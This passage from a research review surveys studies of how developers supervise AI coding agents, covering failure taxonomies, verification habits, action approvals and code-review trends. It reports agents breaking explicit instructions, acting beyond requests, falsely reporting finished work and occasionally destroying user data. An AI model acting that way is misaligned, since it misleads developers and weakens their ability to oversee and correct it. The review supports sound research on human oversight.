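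Pushback also depends on how easily developers can see a fault. It reached 74% in a group of prompts about user interfaces, where a developer can tell at a glance that a button is in the wrong place. Some of these messages may express preferences about how a page should look rather than point out faults. The log also shows no pushback when a developer fixes the button herself without telling the agent.

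### How agents departed from what developers wanted

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used developers' objections to study what went wrong in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 14,789 came from SpecStory exports and 5,785 from SWE-chat's first release, so the results are not independent of the earlier findings from those sources.

A language model read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes in which the agent had failed to do what the developer asked or meant. It then checked each episode against the conversation and kept the 16,118 it found to be supported. Two people reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93%. Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven categories, plus a small "other" group. An episode could belong to more than one category, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

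| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor sessions | Command-line sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the fault | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
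| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Faulty code is only fourth on the list. In one case, the agent misread a request to split a list into pages and made it scroll endlessly, so the developer had to ask how to reach the next page. Another developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format without being asked. In a third case, the agent reported that all ten parts of a task were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because a database column was missing.

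The study counts an episode only if the developer objected in a later message, so it misses mistakes that developers fixed silently or never noticed. Tang and colleagues think small coding errors are more likely to be missed this way than failures to follow instructions, so faulty code may be more common than the table shows. False reports of success may also be more common, since a developer who believes one has no reason to object.

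The definition also affects the findings about recovery. Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. Agents may correct themselves more often than these figures show, because mistakes they noticed and repaired before the developer complained wouldn't normally be in the data.

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, the developer said that an agent's changes had destroyed existing user data.

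The study found 13.2 episodes per 100 developer messages in editor sessions and 5.1 in command-line sessions, where developers direct the agent from a text window. Broken instructions make up a larger share of the command-line episodes, but multiplying the shares by these rates shows they are less frequent there, at about 2.5 per 100 messages compared with roughly 4 in editors. The two kinds of session involved different people, agents and tasks, so the gap may have little to do with the interface.

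These rates are also far below the 41% of turns in which Baumann and colleagues found pushback in SWE-chat's first release, which supplied more than two thirds of the command-line sessions. But the two studies counted different things. One of Tang and colleagues' episodes can include several complaints, and they discarded any episode that the conversation didn't clearly support.

Episodes became less frequent overall between February 2025 and April 2026. The share involving broken instructions or inaccurate reports grew, while the share involving faulty code fell.

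### Asking developers what they do

Developers can report decisions that logs don't record, but their reports may not match what they do. Most engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* rejected deploying AI-written code without review, but an engineer with that view may still approve a long change after reading half of it when rushed.

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) shows how researchers could compare such beliefs with behaviour. Students solved 14 programming problems with recommendations from a chatbot, some deliberately misleading. The researchers measured over-reliance as the percentage of misleading recommendations each student followed. They also asked students about their habits, including whether they accepted suggestions without understanding them. A similar test with professionals would show how far their accounts of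 their own habits can be trusted, at least on short problems with known answers.

### What a measure of reliance on advice would need

To measure reliance on advice, researchers need to know what the AI answered, what the developer then decided, and whether the answer was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* explains that common measures of adoption don't show whether following the advice was appropriate.

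Suppose two developers each receive 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The first follows 72 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, while the second follows all 80 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Both follow 82% of the answers, but the first acts on half of the wrong ones and rejects eight correct ones, while the second acts on only a tenth of the wrong ones. To count over-reliance in the narrow sense, researchers would also have to decide which of the wrong answers a reasonable check would have caught.

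The final result doesn't show whether ChatGPT was right or whether the user followed its advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quiz questions. In 65 of them, students followed correct advice from ChatGPT and answered correctly, but in another 66 they followed correct advice and still got the question wrong. Someone looking only at the students' answers could have blamed ChatGPT for those 66 mistakes.

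Most professional advice has no answer key to check it against. Researchers could save each ChatGPT answer and ask the developer a day or two later whether she had followed, changed or ignored it. Engineers who didn't know her decision could then judge the advice. They would need to know more about the project than she had typed, because an engineer who saw only the chat might approve the order-storage advice from the first section without knowing what the shop would later need.

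## Judging whether answers are checked

The code a developer commits after following ChatGPT's advice may look the same whether she accepted the advice at a glance or spent an hour trying to prove it wrong. Researchers therefore need evidence of the checking itself.

The simplest way to find out whether developers check answers is to ask them. They can report checks that no log would contain, such as comparing a result with what they know about the subject. Some reports are wrong, like those of the developers in the first section who thought AI had sped them up. But in the experiment where students built a web game, Balepur and colleagues found that participants' ratings of how well they understood their code broadly matched their test results.

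Researchers who watch developers work don't have to rely on the developers' memory, and they can ask about a check as it happens. However, a developer may read more carefully with a researcher on the call, and she chooses a task she is willing to show. A one-hour session also can't show whether she still reads every line at the end of a long week.

Screen recordings and eye trackers show which code a developer had in front of her, but not whether she understood it or was just looking for somewhere to paste something.

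Researchers can also study the records of colleagues reviewing code. Projects keep these records anyway, so being studied doesn't change how developers behave. But a reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully or not at all, and a review that took three days may have involved an hour of work. The records also omit any checks the author made before opening the pull request.

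### Checking a chatbot's code by running it

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts of AI use by researchers who write code. In a survey in July and August 2025, each respondent described one recent task and explained how they decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues could classify 506 accounts. ChatGPT was the main AI tool for 62% of these respondents.

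| Check the respondent described | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph the code produced | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the subject, or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
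| Had another person look | 2.0% |

About 44% of the accounts described more than one check. Most of the figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted only what people wrote down. When someone said she looked at the graph, they counted only that, although she must have run the code to get one. They counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent mentioned a set of automated tests. But some people may have claimed more care than they took, although one admitted, "I guess I am frequently running untested code."

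Respondents' checks varied with the task. When they wanted a graph, 56 of 100 judged the result by looking at it, which is a sensible way to check visual details such as line colour. When debugging, 31 of 88 checked the answer only by running the code. This was less common for statistical analysis (7 of 55) and for mathematical or scientific computing (7 of 59).

O'Brien and colleagues can't tell whether the respondents who were debugging made harmless repairs to punctuation or kept changing code until the error message disappeared. Respondents seem to have been aware of this difficulty, since they rated their confidence in judging the AI's output lower for debugging (3.86 out of 5) than for graphs (4.32).

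However, people's confidence was unrelated to which checks they reported or how many. It rose with their confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (0.30). Some people may be relying on trust instead of checking, or their brief written responses may not be detailed enough to show a connection. The trust ratings from the 24 engineers in 2023 also don't show what anyone did with an answer.

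These respondents don't represent developers at software companies well. Most worked at American universities, 40.5% were student research assistants, and only 2% were research software engineers. About a third regularly had their code reviewed and 29% regularly wrote unit tests, which left many respondents without reviewers or tests to rely on.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest judging a check by whether it brings in evidence from outside the person's exchange with the AI. A published result, a calculation by hand or a colleague's opinion does this, but running the code or asking the same AI to explain it doesn't. This distinction seems more useful than whether a check is formal, because a test suite may repeat a fault if the AI wrote it from its own faulty code. Working out one answer on paper takes five minutes and doesn't depend on the AI.

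### Where people look when an agent writes the code

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) at Oregon State University recorded the screens of 11 students as each completed two 20-minute programming sessions. In one session, students used GitHub Copilot Chat, an editor assistant, and applied its suggestions themselves. In the other, a Cursor agent edited the files. Each student worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar program in the other.

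The researchers divided the sessions into cycles. Each cycle starts when the student visits the prompt box and lasts until the next visit, including whatever the student looked at in between.

| What students did | With the assistant | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read code, in their own project (share of cycles) | 73% | 29% |
| Read code, in the unfamiliar program (share of cycles) | 62% | 34% |
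| Looked at the running program (share of cycles) | 47% | 83% |
| Went to the code straight after reading the AI's answer (share of moves) | 76% | 32% |

With the assistant, the students' most common cycle went from the prompt to the AI's answer and then to the code. With the agent, they most often went straight from the prompt to the running program without reading the answer or the code.

The difference in code reading is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it comes from how the study was set up. To apply a suggestion from the assistant, a student had to open the code and find the right place for it, which the recording would show as reading. The researchers had also asked students to let the agent make the changes. They excluded every cycle in which a student looked at nothing before sending another prompt, so the percentages cover only cycles in which the student looked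 at something.

Looking at the running program isn't necessarily a worse check. One student asked for a slightly bigger shadow, which is best judged on screen. But watching the program run would be a poor way to find out that an ordering program silently drops some foreign customers.

Schutz and colleagues also measured brain activity with EEG (sensors on the scalp). A ratio they use to estimate mental effort was higher with the agent. The ratio doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked, and only three students were recorded using the agent on their own projects.

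### Experienced developers and their agents

Students with 20 minutes may behave differently from people who are paid to keep software working. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years of professional experience. They conclude that experienced developers don't "vibe code", which means trusting the AI instead of reviewing its code carefully, and that they keep control through planning and validation.

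In the observations, participants spent 45 minutes on a task of their own choice while thinking aloud. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made. All nine were working within their expertise, according to the results section, but the methods section lists one of them as working outside it. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and watched the agent's decisions and the running program, without necessarily reading the code. Two of these three stopped the agent from installing extra software. The remaining participant wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations.

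Participants also limited how much the agent did at once. Two had plans of 70 steps or more but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The typical participant had it complete fewer than two steps per prompt, which left little to review each time.

Survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time. Twenty-three thought agents were unsuited to producing finished code that needed no changes or checking, while five thought they were suited to it. The researchers had invited GitHub users involved with AI projects, and 6% responded. These users are probably keener on agents than most developers, but it isn't clear whether that makes them more or less careful.

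For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewees described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work, possibly because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly.

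The interviewees talked about review more than any other kind of oversight, and they had found ways to shorten it. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the changes for anything odd, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read in full. Even if they are, the first two are known to fail, because agents sometimes break explicit instructions and tests sometimes miss faults.

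One interviewee had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." An observer would have recorded a complete code review, but reading every line is weak evidence of checking if the reader can't recognise a mistake.

How closely people checked code also depended on what it was for. One interviewee read and approved every line because colleagues would ask exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent work unsupervised on a demonstration that nobody would keep.

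### What supervision consists of

Developers may also leave an agent alone while it works and check the result afterwards. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers during tasks of about 40 minutes, then had each draw a diagram of how they supervise agents. The researchers used the diagrams and observations to describe seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, correcting the agent with another prompt, fixing the code by hand, and updating the instructions for future tasks.

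Participants insisted that waiting was different from monitoring. One said he might watch YouTube while the agent worked, but he then checked how many tests had passed and tried the new feature by hand. A study that measured only attention during the agent's run would have missed both checks.

Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Developers in these threads put much of their effort into planning, hoping to have less to correct later. They also saved instructions for reuse and had other agents do some of the supervision, although AI reviewers miss errors and sometimes break correct code.

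The study describes how developers organise supervision but not how common each stage is. The researchers picked the threads with the most passages about supervision, so people who do little of it were less likely to appear. Before the drawing exercise, they also showed participants an older model of supervision, based on machines such as autopilots. They told participants not to feel bound by it, but it may have influenced the diagrams.

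### Approving an agent's actions

An agent may ask permission to run a command, read a file or contact another service. Some of these actions can do harm without changing the code. For example, a command could delete a customer database, and a colleague who later reviewed the code would see nothing wrong.

In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents.

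The survey is too small to show whether people who review code carefully are also more careful about approving actions. Their odds of often approving something without a close look could be anywhere from less than half those of other users to about 40% higher. "At least one of seven types" also covers very different risks, and approving a web search without a close look may be reasonable. The share who often approved an action this way ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected tools.

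People who inspected diffs (displays of exactly what changed in each file) were, however, less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, such as changing the settings of a live system, without a close look. Among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and grow tired of permission requests.

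Sixty-nine percent of the respondents agreed that reviewing line by line can't keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

To check code, 38% relied on automated tests and 21% on another developer. These shares are many times higher than those in the researchers' accounts, but the surveys' questions differed. Wu and colleagues gave people a list of checks, which reminds them of ones they might not mention unprompted. They also asked about general habits, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about one occasion.

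Online surveys that pay participants can also attract unusable responses. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast. Some of the other discarded submissions were duplicates, and five came from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models.

### What happens in code review

Besides the developer who used the AI, teams rely on code reviewers to check its output. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after their projects began using agents. Code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which looks like evidence that agents make people careless.

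But Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, and their reviews changed in much the same way. This kind of comparison is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the group with agents) − (change in the comparison group)

Suppose the average review time fell from 20 hours to 14 in projects with agents, and from 24 to 18 in the others. Review time fell by six hours in both groups, so the estimated effect of agents is zero. Someone who studied only the first group would have reported a 30% drop and probably attributed it to the agents.

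Provided the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, the comparison rules out adopting an agent as the main explanation for quicker reviews, but it doesn't rule out AI in general. Developers in the comparison group could have used chatbots or editor assistants, or run an agent on their own computers without leaving a trace in the repository. If this made everyone review faster, the calculation would subtract that effect along with every other shared trend.

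Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer and testing improved slightly, and both changes exceeded those in the comparison group. Longer descriptions could help reviewers, but agents can write them, so they don't necessarily mean developers explained their work more carefully.

Code review inside companies seems to have become harder. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, developers opened 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The number of tasks the firms completed didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

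This design rules out permanent differences between firms, such as some always having had slower reviewers, and trends that affected all the firms equally. Other changes in a firm around the time of adoption, such as a reorganisation, could still explain the results. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and trials took, which had little to do with how fast the firm was growing. That is plausible, though a firm that approves tools quickly may also be changing in other ways.

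The extra comments suggest that reviewers were still reading the pull requests. Longer review times are harder to interpret, because a pull request may sit unopened for most of that time.

News reports describe a similar bottleneck. Quartz (2026) reports research in which AI tools increased lines of code by 741%, code submitted for review by 65% and finished releases by 20%. The article also gives a much higher figure for code submitted for review, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but the gains shrank at each stage. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood also attributes the gap to the steps people still carry out. The two articles may describe the same research, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

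### Do professionals stay in control?

The view that professionals stay in control is well supported if control means deciding what the agent does. Experienced developers in the 2025 and 2026 studies planned the work and sent back results they didn't like. SWE-chat's logs also support this view, since developers pushed back about as often when agents wrote all the committed code as when agents wrote none of it. The view is less well supported if control means understanding everything the agent wrote, since half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand.

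Some apparent disagreements between studies come from their samples. Huang and colleagues observed 12 people using agent-written code, and nine (75%) reviewed every change. In the 2026 survey, only 52% carefully reviewed most or all of the agent-written code. With only 12 people observed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%, so the gap could be chance. The observed developers also knew someone was watching, and the survey took place a year later, when agents could do more. Developers may have reviewed less code as agents improved, but none of these studies observed the same developers in both years.

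The students in the EEG study read much less code with an agent than most of the observed professionals did. They had 20 minutes, no colleagues to answer to, and no consequences to face if the code was bad. Their behaviour may be a fair guide to how people build prototypes, since some of the professionals Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also checked prototypes less.

Two pairs of findings are harder to reconcile. The interviewees in 2025 rarely watched agents at work, but 57% of the survey respondents in 2026 said they watch the output and intervene when needed. This may be because agents took on longer tasks in between, which gives people more to watch, or because some respondents counted an occasional glance as watching. Awan found no sign that agents changed review beyond the general trend, while Chen and Stratton found that agents made review slower and drew more comments. Company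 staff usually need a colleague's approval, whereas a volunteer project can leave a pull request unanswered, so agents may affect review differently in the two settings. If so, neither result should be applied to the other setting.

To show that checking weakens as output grows, researchers would need to see the same people checking each change less as the number of changes rises. The 69% who say line-by-line review can't keep up are only giving their opinion. The team studies come closer, but neither shows agents making review more careless. Developers may now check their own code less and leave more for reviewers to find. That would fit both the survey and the company records, but no study here tracks how the same change is checked first by its author and then by a reviewer.

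There is better evidence that people have changed what they check. Developers using agents look more at plans, test results and the running program, and less at individual lines of code. This works for mistakes that show up in those places, but it offers little protection against mistakes like the bad advice about storing a shop's orders.

### Checks for each kind of task

Developers seem to give agents about as much freedom on one kind of task as on another. In the 2026 survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in this freedom, and differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. A team could instead agree on checks for each kind of task.

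In the table below, E marks an entry based on evidence, meaning a study measured it or recorded a real case. R marks an entry based on reasoning about how the work is done. Nearly all the suggested checks are marked R, because few studies have tested whether adding a check reduces errors.

| Task | What would reveal an error | Who would see it | Check to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The program does something the explanation didn't predict (R) | The developer, but readers often miss errors: they overlooked 39% of the misinformation in one test of ChatGPT's answers (E) | Use the explanation to predict the result for one input, then run it (R) |
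| Advice | The design can't meet a later need (R) | A colleague, if the pull request gives the reasoning; otherwise whoever maintains the program later (R) | Before building anything, write down the options and have someone who knows the project argue against the chosen one (R) |
| Debugging | The failure comes back (E), or something nearby stops working (R) | The developer, if the symptom remains (E); users, if only the symptom has gone (R) | Keep a test that reproduces the fault, add a similar case, and repeat both if the fault is occasional (R) |
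| Documentation | Someone follows the instructions and they don't work (E) | A maintainer (E) or a reader (R); possibly nobody, if the mistake is in an explanation (R) | Have someone other than the author follow each step on a freshly set-up computer (R) |
| Code | It fails when run, or fails a test that covers the fault (E) | The developer first, then a reviewer (E) | Write tests from the requirements, not from the code (E, but weak); if an agent wrote it, also review the commands it ran (R) |
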